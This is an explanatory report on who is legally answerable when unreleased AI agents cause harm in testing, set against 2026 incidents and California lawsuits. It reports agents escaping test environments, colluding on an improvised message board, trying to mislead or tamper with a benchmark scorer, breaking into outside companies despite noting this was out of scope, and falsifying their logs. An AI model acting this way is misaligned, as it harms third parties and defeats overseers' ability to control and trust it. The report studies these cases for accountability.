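# Who answers when an unreleased AI system causes harm during testing: the company, its executives or the state

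## Internal AI systems and the ways of answering for harm

An internal AI system is a model or agent that its developer trains, tests or uses in-house and has not released. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many actions on computers, such as reading files, running programs and sending requests to other machines. Developers test these systems in a test environment, a set of computers that should have no open path to the outside world. In 2026 several internal systems got out of their test environments and broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests. Lawyers, legislators and scholars now disagree about who should answer for this: the company, the people who run it, or the state that left it largely unsupervised. They disagree partly because "responsible" can mean several different relations between a person and a harm.

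### How an internal system differs from a released one

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, and distinguishes this from development, when the system is not yet in operation. The term "internal system" is broader because it covers both models being tested and models that staff already use for daily work. A rule that applies only to "deployment" may therefore not cover testing at all.

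Companies normally train a released model to refuse harmful requests, and add content filters and limits on use. Inside the company, staff often work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. According to Kwon and Casper, this is because researchers get more value from an unrestricted model and the company knows who its users are. Testers also use it to find out whether a model can, for example, break into a computer, because a model that refuses may still have the ability, and someone could find a way round the refusal. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes a test of this kind, in which the operator had disabled the safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and outputs) to measure raw capability. This is a legitimate purpose, but it means that the most dangerous configuration of a model is often one that only its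 developer runs.

Access also differs. Customers use a released model through an interface that limits, meters and logs what they do. Employees may be able to rewrite an internal model's standing instructions or connect it to other AI systems, and the model itself may have permission to change code and start training runs. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that such systems might come to write code faster than human engineers could review it. They called their picture of internal practice speculative because companies had published so little about it.

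Internal AI systems receive little outside supervision. Once a company sells a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. An internal system gets no such scrutiny unless the developer invites an outside evaluator, a firm or public body that tests the system on the developer's behalf or with its permission. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration before testing begins.

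### Causing, deserving blame, being liable, giving an account

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, separates cause from blame with the example of a scientist who handles a glass tube of poison. If a fly gets into her eye and she stumbles, breaking the tube and killing colleagues, she is only causally responsible. If she drops the tube on purpose to kill them, she is also morally responsible, so others may rightly blame or punish her. The duties of a role create an intermediate case. A scientist whose job includes checking the tubes for cracks can be blamed for skipping the check, even though she meant no harm.

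A person is legally liable when a court or authority can order them to pay or stop, or can punish them. This can happen to people whom nobody would blame, such as an employer whose driver runs a red light on a delivery. Someone who must give an account has to explain to a victim, a regulator or the public what happened, whether or not payment or punishment follows. An airline, for example, must explain a crash to investigators long before anyone has settled whose fault it was. Conversely, a developer could pay a victim under a confidential settlement that admits no fault, without the public ever learning what went wrong.

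An AI system that causes harm cannot at present be a defendant. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality in English law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties, own property, sue and be sued. Without it, an AI system cannot be named in a claim and has no money of its own to pay damages. The Cambridge chapter adds that punishment makes sense only for a being that the reactions of others can affect, physically or mentally, and that present AI systems cannot be affected in this way.

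Legislatures could make an AI system itself liable for harm by giving it legal personality. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, considers this option. Part of the reason is concern about "liability gaps", in which no person or company is liable for what an AI system does, according to Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025). Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality* reports the argument that separating developers from liability might lead them to innovate more. A victim would object to that separation, because the claim would be against a program with no assets unless the law also required somebody to fund it.

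### Five legal routes and one deleted database

Suppose that a developer called Larch tests an agent with its safeguards off. The task is to clear old records from a set of dummy servers. An engineer has forgotten to close a connection between the test environment and the internet, and the agent deletes the customer database of a seed merchant who has never heard of Larch. The merchant loses $200,000 in orders. (Larch, the merchant and the sum are inventions.)

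*Negligence* is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. The merchant would have to prove four things:

- duty: Larch owed care to people in the merchant's position, although the two have no contract;
- breach: Larch did less than a reasonable developer would have done, for which the open connection is the obvious evidence;
- causation: the lapse led to the deletion, and usually also that harm of this kind was foreseeable;
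- damage: the merchant suffered a loss that courts compensate, which is less certain for lost orders than for a burnt warehouse, because many courts restrict claims for purely financial loss.

Breach may be hard to prove. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report from the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that there are no clear standards for developing and deploying AI, so a court has little to measure reasonable care against. A merchant who kept no backup may also be found partly at fault and recover less, or nothing. Haykel counts four US states and the District of Columbia where a claimant who is even one per cent at fault recovers nothing. Twelve states reduce the award in proportion to the claimant's fault, however high, and 33 bar the claim once that share reaches 50 or 51 per cent.

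*Vicarious liability* makes one party liable for another's wrong, most often an employer for what an employee does in the course of the job. If the engineer was negligent, Larch is liable, even if its managers chose, trained and supervised the engineer well. The AI agent is a harder case because it is not an employee and, without legal personality, cannot commit a legal wrong. Hilbert thinks the law of agency (the rules on people who act on another's behalf) clearly covers the company that deploys an AI system, but finds it unclear how far it covers the company that trained the system. Much of that difficulty does not arise in an internal test, because the same company usually did both.

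*Strict liability* is liability for harm however careful the defendant was. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable for the harm it does even if it escapes from a well-built cage. Under strict liability, the merchant would need to prove only the deletion, its source and the loss, not the engineer's lapse. Courts and legislatures have confined strict liability to certain activities and defective products, and some scholars propose extending it to advanced AI.

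In a case of *criminal liability*, the state prosecutes and must meet an intent requirement, which means proving the defendant's state of mind. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, ranks these states of mind from purpose through knowledge and recklessness down to negligence. Offences of computer intrusion and damage usually require one of the higher grades. An engineer who forgot a connection neither meant to harm anyone nor knew that harm would follow. But a manager who read a warning about the open connection and ordered the test anyway would have been reckless, because recklessness means consciously disregarding a serious risk. A conviction would lead to a fine or prison, and the merchant would receive money only if the court also ordered restitution.

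*Regulatory penalties* are fines or orders that a public authority imposes for breach of a statutory duty. That duty may concern something other than the deletion. For example, if a statute gives Larch 15 days to report a serious incident, as California's does for the incidents it covers, Larch breaches the statute by missing that deadline, whether or not it was careless with the connection.

### The company and the people behind it

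Larch, the defendant throughout, is a company, which the law treats as a person. It can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and a court can fine it but cannot imprison it. It is also legally separate from its owners. The House of Lords applied this principle in 1896 in *Salomon v A Salomon & Co*. A bootmaker had turned his business into a company and held almost all its shares. When the company failed, its unpaid creditors could claim against the company but not against him.

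Limited liability is the financial side of that separation. Shareholders can lose only what they paid, or promised to pay, for their shares. The merchant's damages come out of Larch's assets and insurance. If these run out, the merchant cannot recover the rest from the shareholders, except in the rare cases where a court disregards the company because its owners abused the form. A large developer could easily pay a $200,000 claim. A small one, or a thinly funded subsidiary that exists to run tests, might go bankrupt over a bigger claim, and the victims would then bear the rest of the loss.

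Shareholders elect a board of directors, which sets the company's course and oversees its management. The board appoints officers, such as the chief executive, who run the company from day to day. One person can hold all three roles, as founders often do. None of them is liable to the merchant merely for holding a role, but each is liable for wrongs he or she personally commits. The merchant could sue the engineer as well as Larch, though few engineers could pay $200,000. Directors and officers also owe duties to the company itself. In US corporate law, these include a duty of oversight, which requires them to set up reporting on central risks and act on warnings. Limited liability protects these people as shareholders but doesn't shield them from liability for what they do as managers.

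### Matthias's responsibility gap

The legal routes above assume that some person or company can fairly answer for what a machine did. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias denied this for machines that learn. He started from the principle that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, control passes from maker to user through the operating manual. The user answers for the result of running the machine as the manual specifies, and the maker answers if the machine departs from the manual.

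A learning machine breaks this arrangement because it changes its own rules while it operates. Matthias imagined a vehicle on Mars that learns from video images which terrain is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command this. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the vehicle chose its path based on experience it gathered after landing. Matthias added that mistakes are part of how machines learn by trial and error, and no programmer can remove them in advance. Society must then either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of their actions.

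Matthias discussed moral responsibility and legal liability together, and his conclusion goes further than his argument supports. Lack of control is a reason to withhold blame, and it may defeat a negligence claim or a prosecution. It has much less force against vicarious or strict liability, which do not depend on the defendant's personal fault. Matthias himself noted that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxation and insurance.

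Even as a claim about blame, the argument has met a strong reply. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares the user of a learning machine to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver has no control at the moment of the crash, but we still hold the driver responsible because he or she knew of the risk, could weigh it and chose to drive. Hilbert extends this reasoning to everyone involved in an AI system, including those who chose its training goals and data and those who decided where to run it and with which safeguards. He compares the maker of a language model to someone who chooses a die with an enormous number of sides but not how it lands.

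The reply is convincing in Larch's case. Its staff could foresee that an agent with the power to delete files, an open connection and no safeguards might delete something belonging to a stranger, even though they did not foresee the loss of this merchant's records. Larch also could not argue that doing without the machine was unrealistic, as Matthias argued for society at large, because it could have run the same test a day later with the connection closed.

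The reply has limits, because tracing a harm back to human choices establishes cause but not blame, as the example of the scientist with a fly in her eye shows. The Cambridge chapter concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could or should have foreseen the consequences. This matters particularly in testing, because a developer often runs a test to discover abilities it does not yet know about. The developer can say that it did not expect the agent to be able to do what it did, but critics can answer that anyone who tests a system for dangerous abilities has already accepted that it may have them.

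### When nobody outside knows

A victim may also be left without an answer simply because they cannot find out who is responsible. The same chapter gives the example of a walker who steps in chewing gum and cannot find out who dropped it, though that person deserves a reprimand. This is a gap in knowledge, whereas Matthias described a gap in responsibility itself. Disasters with many contributors raise a related difficulty. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, several people were at fault, and it was hard to work out what each had contributed.

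With internal systems, outsiders may not even know that there was a test. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem for regulators: "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". Matthias observed that an agent can also act beyond its maker's view, so that the developer too may learn of a fault only much later. The result can be an accountability gap, in which someone is plainly at fault for a harm but nobody can make any person or body explain it, repair it or bear a penalty. The seed merchant sees an empty database and may suspect a failed disk, a careless employee or a criminal. Unless Larch comes forward or an investigator traces the deletion, the merchant has no one to sue, and the prosecutor and the regulator have no case to open.

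## What unreleased systems did in 2026 and how each incident came to light

Several of the organisations that AI systems broke into during tests in 2026 learned what had happened only when a developer wrote to them, weeks or months later. The known exception is Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models and datasets. It detected an intruder in July and announced this before anyone knew whose software was responsible. OpenAI then found that the intruder was its own software, Anthropic searched its records and found similar cases, and Meta and Google followed with admissions of their own. Most of the details come from the developers themselves, so they are better evidence for what the companies admit than for what they deny.

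### What OpenAI was testing

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running ExploitGym, a standard set of tasks that measures whether an AI model can find and exploit security flaws in software. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said it had switched off its safety classifiers to measure raw capability. The agents could install software from an internal service from within their test environments, but they were not supposed to have access to the internet or to each other.

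Two models took part. A research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents did most of the damage. Only a few staff used it, and OpenAI never meant to release it. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product, though the version in the test ran with reduced safeguards. A law that covered only unreleased models would therefore have applied to most of this event but not all of it.

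An "agent" here is a single run of a model on a single task, so one model can run as thousands of agents at once. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

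### Warnings from May to July

In May, before the message board, some agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the internal software service when they could not finish tasks because files were missing or out of reach. By 26 May agents had used that service to reach the internet, and around the same time an OpenAI team saw both the notes and the forbidden internet access. Also on 26 May, 46 days before the main attack, other agents wrote files to Hugging Face without permission, through accounts that belonged to other people. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July intrusion.

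The next warning was an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the software service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked the service out. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, and on 6 July they reported the flaw to the software's maker.

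OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again within minutes of midnight on 8 July, and by that evening they had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the chronology as a series of signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying that with hindsight some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also said that staff had seen an earlier message board in May and June, but that the leaders in charge of incident response had not grasped its significance in early July.

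The dates are probably reliable, because a company has little reason to invent such facts about itself. They also limit how far OpenAI can claim to have been surprised. The agents that reached Hugging Face used a previously unknown flaw, but OpenAI had known for at least ten days that its agents were attacking the service meant to contain them.

### What the agents reached and who noticed

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruder's actions between 9 and 13 July. The intruder averaged one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days. It first prepared on a computer that a third party was renting from the cloud company Modal, then began the break-in on 11 July.

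According to OpenAI, by 13 July its agents had run their own code on 41 of the machines that Hugging Face uses to process datasets. They had administrator-level control of one server cluster, had taken production credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and had downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied a private file from a user's account. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that the company hosts.

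In updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the incident extended beyond Hugging Face and that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and hold material for the attack, stored data in another, and only read the contents of the remaining two. OpenAI saw no evidence of wider harm to those services.

Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion first. The company publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. It had worked out that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but did not know which model it was or whose. It analysed the logs with its own AI agents, which did in hours what it estimated would usually take days. Few victims, least of all small businesses, could have done this.

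OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert flagged agents that were taking over parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. While cleaning up, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had stolen them. This exchange was how OpenAI discovered that its agents were the attacker, as Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drawing on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

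OpenAI told the public on 21 July, crediting its own security team with discovering the "anomalous activity internally". That is accurate for the takeover of OpenAI's systems on 19 July, but Hugging Face had found and announced the intrusion into its own systems before OpenAI made the connection. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, OpenAI might still have traced the stolen credentials back to it, but only after OpenAI's agents had attacked OpenAI's own systems.

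OpenAI stopped the evaluation that week, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model.

### What the agents seemed to be pursuing

OpenAI said in its statement of 21 July that the intrusion was an attempt to get the test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Hugging Face's investigators also believed that the agents were trying to steal answers. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account of the intrusion, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

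Wijk and colleagues interpreted the motive differently. Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks, because the flaw they were told to exploit could not be exploited. These agents looked for ways to cheat and found each other on the message board. Each task asked for a "flag", a secret piece of data that proves a successful break-in. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they no longer needed to steal answers.

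The agents did not simply submit the flags, because they expected the scorer, the program that marks the test, to check how they had obtained them. They had concluded from a paper describing the benchmark that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on ways to mislead or tamper with the scorer, and this work led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues judge that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. They understand that OpenAI had never built the check the agents expected, so the agents could have cheated successfully by submitting their flags, without the intrusion.

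Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it lay outside their assigned tasks. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some falsification, all of it on a small scale. An investigator who relies on an agent's logs therefore has to allow for falsified entries.

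The investigators disclosed several limits on their work. They spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July, and almost every transcript they read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the events of May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also acknowledged that they knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

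Their account is still better evidence of motive than OpenAI's first statement. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, while OpenAI published its version a day after learning that its agents were involved. Nobody independent has examined OpenAI's conduct before 7 July in the same way, and a negligence claim would largely depend on that conduct.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

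Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, started looking for similar cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three break-ins at three organisations, involving six runs, or about one in 23,500.

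All of these runs were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside evaluator, had supplied the test environment. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not have to defeat a barrier to get out. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand, or watching the logs as the tests ran, would have helped expose the problem sooner.

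Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm. The fictional target shared its name with a real company, and in four runs the model attacked the real one. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. The model recognised in its reasoning in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. In September, Anthropic disclosed in a longer assessment that the model had also deleted records, which the company's July account had not mentioned.

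Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model took the company's credentials and used them to enter its database. In the third case, an internal research model probed roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and ended the attack when it concluded the target was real.

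Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to contact the third.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first, AI-assisted search had missed. They included a January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that the model gained administrator access, changed settings and read personal information. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these four.

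Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), arguing that Claude had mistaken the real internet for part of a simulation. By September it considered this too generous. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes its models' conduct to biased reasoning and recklessness, and regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

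The same caution applies to what Wijk and colleagues concluded about OpenAI's agents, because they too relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, although they could compare it with what hundreds of agents did over several days. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### Meta and Google

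Meta's case became public through a leak. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited unnamed people who said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company during a test and changed that company's internal systems. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The cause was again a misconfigured test environment.

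Irregular had also set up that environment, and told NPR (2026) that the incident was of the same nature as Anthropic's. Meta would not tell NPR more about what its model had done. Without a date for the intrusion, outsiders cannot work out how long Meta took to disclose it.

Google's case is the least documented. Its Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May, during a test that Irregular ran, according to a news report that Willison (2026) quotes. Google confirmed the intrusions only after Meta's admission, so the confirmation came at least 66 days after they happened.

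Irregular was involved in all three developers' incidents, which complicates the question of who should answer for them. Each developer chose to test its model with the safeguards off or reduced, or at least allowed another company to do so, but someone else had built the environment with the open connection. Anthropic responded that it would approach the repairs as though it alone were responsible. That statement concerns engineering practice and would not stop Anthropic from arguing in court that Irregular should bear some of the loss.

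### The Australian Medicare portal

The intrusion in Australia began when OpenAI gave an internal agent a research task on medical spending, not a hacking exercise. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament.

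The break-in took place between about 4 and 5 a.m. Canberra time on 19 June (18 June in UTC, which OpenAI uses in its chronology). OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the message about 36 hours later, and the public learned of the incident on 24 September.

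OpenAI told the agency that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the model saw patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or that it deleted anything. That assurance came from the company responsible for the break-in, and the agency took until 15 September to confirm even that the weakness existed.

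### How long each disclosure took

The numbers in brackets are days since the act began. Where a developer gave only a month or a range of months, the numbers are limits rather than exact counts.

| Incident | Date of act (2026) | Who discovered it | When the victim learned | When the public learned | Known damage | Was the model unreleased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, in August | August or September (at least 182) | September (at least 213) | Administrator access; settings changed; personal information read | Yes, an early version |
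| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | April to July | Anthropic, by 24 July | Notice sent 27 July (at most 117) | 30 July (at most 120) | Credentials and user data taken; records deleted | Unclear; a kind of test that Anthropic runs before release |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | April to July | Anthropic, by 24 July | Notice sent 27 July (at most 117) | 30 July (at most 120) | Malicious package run on 15 systems; a security company's database entered | Unclear; a kind of test that Anthropic runs before release |
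| Anthropic, research model | April to July | Anthropic, by 24 July | Notice sent 27 July (at most 117) | 30 July (at most 120) | One company's application entered | Yes |
| Google, Gemini | May | Unknown | Unknown | After 5 August (at least 66) | Three companies' systems entered | Unknown |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June, Canberra time | OpenAI, by 12 August (54) | Email sent 10 September (83), read 11 September (84) | 24 September (97) | Non-public data retrieved; a test file written | Yes, an internal agent |
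| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July (5) | Intrusion by 16 July (5); source on 20 July (9) | Intrusion on 16 July (5); source on 21 July (10) | Code run on 41 machines; credentials, internal data and four code repositories taken | Mainly; GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August | Changes to one company's internal systems | Unknown |

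The earliest of the three break-ins that Anthropic announced in July happened in April, at least 88 days before the victim could have received a notice. For almost all of that time, Anthropic did not know about the break-in. It wrote to the victims three days after finding the three cases and told the public after six days.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in and at least another 29 to tell the agency. The public learned of it 14 days after that. More than a third of the delay in telling the agency came after OpenAI had found the break-in. OpenAI could have shortened the first period with better monitoring, but the second only by deciding to write to the agency sooner.

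### Larger counts and an unconfirmed case

Some reports link OpenAI's agents to an attack on RubyGems, the public registry for software written in Ruby, but the link is unconfirmed. OpenAI's technical report describes a different event, in which the agents used a Ruby package against OpenAI's own systems. The RubyGems attack therefore does not belong on a list of established incidents.

In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, the Attorney General of California alleges a much higher number of incidents. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested that allegation. The complaint's introduction does not define "lost control", so the figure may include both break-ins at other organisations and escapes that harmed nobody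 outside OpenAI. It cannot fairly be compared with Anthropic's count of four, which includes only cases of unauthorised access to outsiders' systems.

OpenAI has also reportedly notified more than 100 organisations, but that figure is the number of recipients rather than incidents. One incident can lead to several notices, as the Hugging Face intrusion did when agents also used accounts on four other services. A notice can also concern something much smaller than a break-in. In July, OpenAI promised to contact the owners of services on which its agents had used a single customer's account, even where it saw no wider effect on the service.

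## The case that the company is liable under existing law

The most direct view is that the developer is already liable and no new law is needed. The developer built the agent, set its task, switched off its safeguards and supplied the computers it ran on. If the agent then breaks into a stranger's systems, the laws on hacking, unfair business practices, nuisance and negligence should apply to the developer as they would if one of its ordinary programs had done the same.

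Two lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court rest on this view. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed the first on 29 September 2026, and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed the second on 16 November. By about 17 November no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken California law, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The claims in both complaints therefore remain allegations, although LASST took much of its account from OpenAI's own technical report.

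### LASST's claim under the state hacking law

Section 502 of California's Penal Code, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, makes computer intrusion a crime and lets the owners of affected systems sue. LASST alleges that OpenAI "[k]nowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused something else to access them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST also alleges that OpenAI took or used data without permission and introduced a "computer contaminant", roughly, code designed to damage, alter or copy out information without the owner's consent.

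Most of this is hard to dispute. OpenAI has admitted that its agents ran code on Hugging Face's machines and took credentials and private code. Hugging Face gave no permission and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The statute also covers causing access, which helps LASST because a company can cause access through a program without any employee accessing the machines directly.

The dispute will probably be over "knowingly". In the Penal Code the word means knowing the facts that make an act an offence. It does not require knowing that the act is illegal, so LASST need not show that anyone at OpenAI knew the access violated section 502. But LASST must show that OpenAI knew of the access and knew that nobody had permitted it, and a company can know this only through someone whose knowledge the law attributes to it.

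LASST's complaint relies partly on the agents' reasoning. It quotes passages in which some of them recognised their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", and one called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". If an employee had written those words at work, a court could treat the employee's knowledge as the company's. But an AI system is neither an employee nor a legal person, and no settled rule treats what a model writes in its reasoning as the knowledge of the company that runs it. Anthropic has also retreated from its own claims about what Claude believed, which gives a court another reason to hesitate.

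What OpenAI's staff knew is a safer basis for the claim. According to *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026), LASST argues that OpenAI knew before the attack that hundreds of its agents were out of control. OpenAI's chronology supports part of this. A team saw forbidden internet access in late May, and by 5 July responders knew that agents had taken over the service meant to contain them. But OpenAI says it discovered that its agents were inside Hugging Face on 20 July, after the attack had ended.

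LASST therefore needs a judge to accept that a company "knowingly" causes a break-in when it restarts agents that it knows have escaped before. This is the weakest part of its claim, because section 502 requires knowledge, and knowing that agents might break into some computer somewhere is closer to recklessness. The claim would be much stronger if internal messages showed that staff knew before July about the files that agents wrote to Hugging Face on 26 May.

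### What a developer may no longer argue

Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which the legislature passed as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that, according to LASST's complaint, lawmakers acted after warnings that AI could behave outside human control.

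Without this section, a developer could try to treat the agent as an independent wrongdoer. A shopkeeper who sells a hammer is not usually liable when the buyer smashes a window with it, because the buyer's free decision comes between the sale and the damage. OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face attack resembles this argument. The company called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This may be a fair warning to other developers, but OpenAI could not use it in a California court to escape liability for its agents' acts.

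The section removes one defence but creates no new claim. A plaintiff suing under section 502 must still prove knowledge, and one alleging negligence must still prove a lapse, a causal link and a loss that the law compensates. The legislature also left defendants free to present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen and the fault of others.

AB 316 bars OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted on their own, but OpenAI can still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected them to act as they did. Much the same evidence would support either argument, so how much the law changes will depend on how strictly judges separate the two, especially when a developer ran the test to find out what a new model could do.

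LASST has a further difficulty, because the section concerns harm to the plaintiff. LASST says that, to its knowledge, it has not been hacked. OpenAI could respond that the section does not apply because its agents did nothing to LASST.

### A plaintiff whom nobody hacked

Section 502 gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the computer or data, so the natural plaintiff is Hugging Face. According to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), LASST founder Tyler Whitmer said he decided that "somebody" had to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not and Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. He has mentioned "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction. A victim may well prefer not to sue a large firm in its own industry, especially one that is also its customer.

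LASST instead sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A business practice that violates another statute, such as section 502, can therefore also be unfair competition. LASST separately argues that OpenAI acted unfairly by "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*), meaning that OpenAI benefits from risky tests while others bear the damage.

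To have standing (the right to bring a claim) under this law, a private plaintiff has had to show since 2004 that it lost money or property because of the practice. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST argues that its staff spent "dozens of hours" explaining the attack to regulators and others when they would have been working on other projects. LASST says it has given three such briefings. Its whole suit depends on whether these hours are enough for standing.

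A precedent favours LASST. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer after the association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the insurer's policy on referrals. Under the ruling, the organisation must have spent the resources in pursuit of a mission it already had, and not on preparing the lawsuit.

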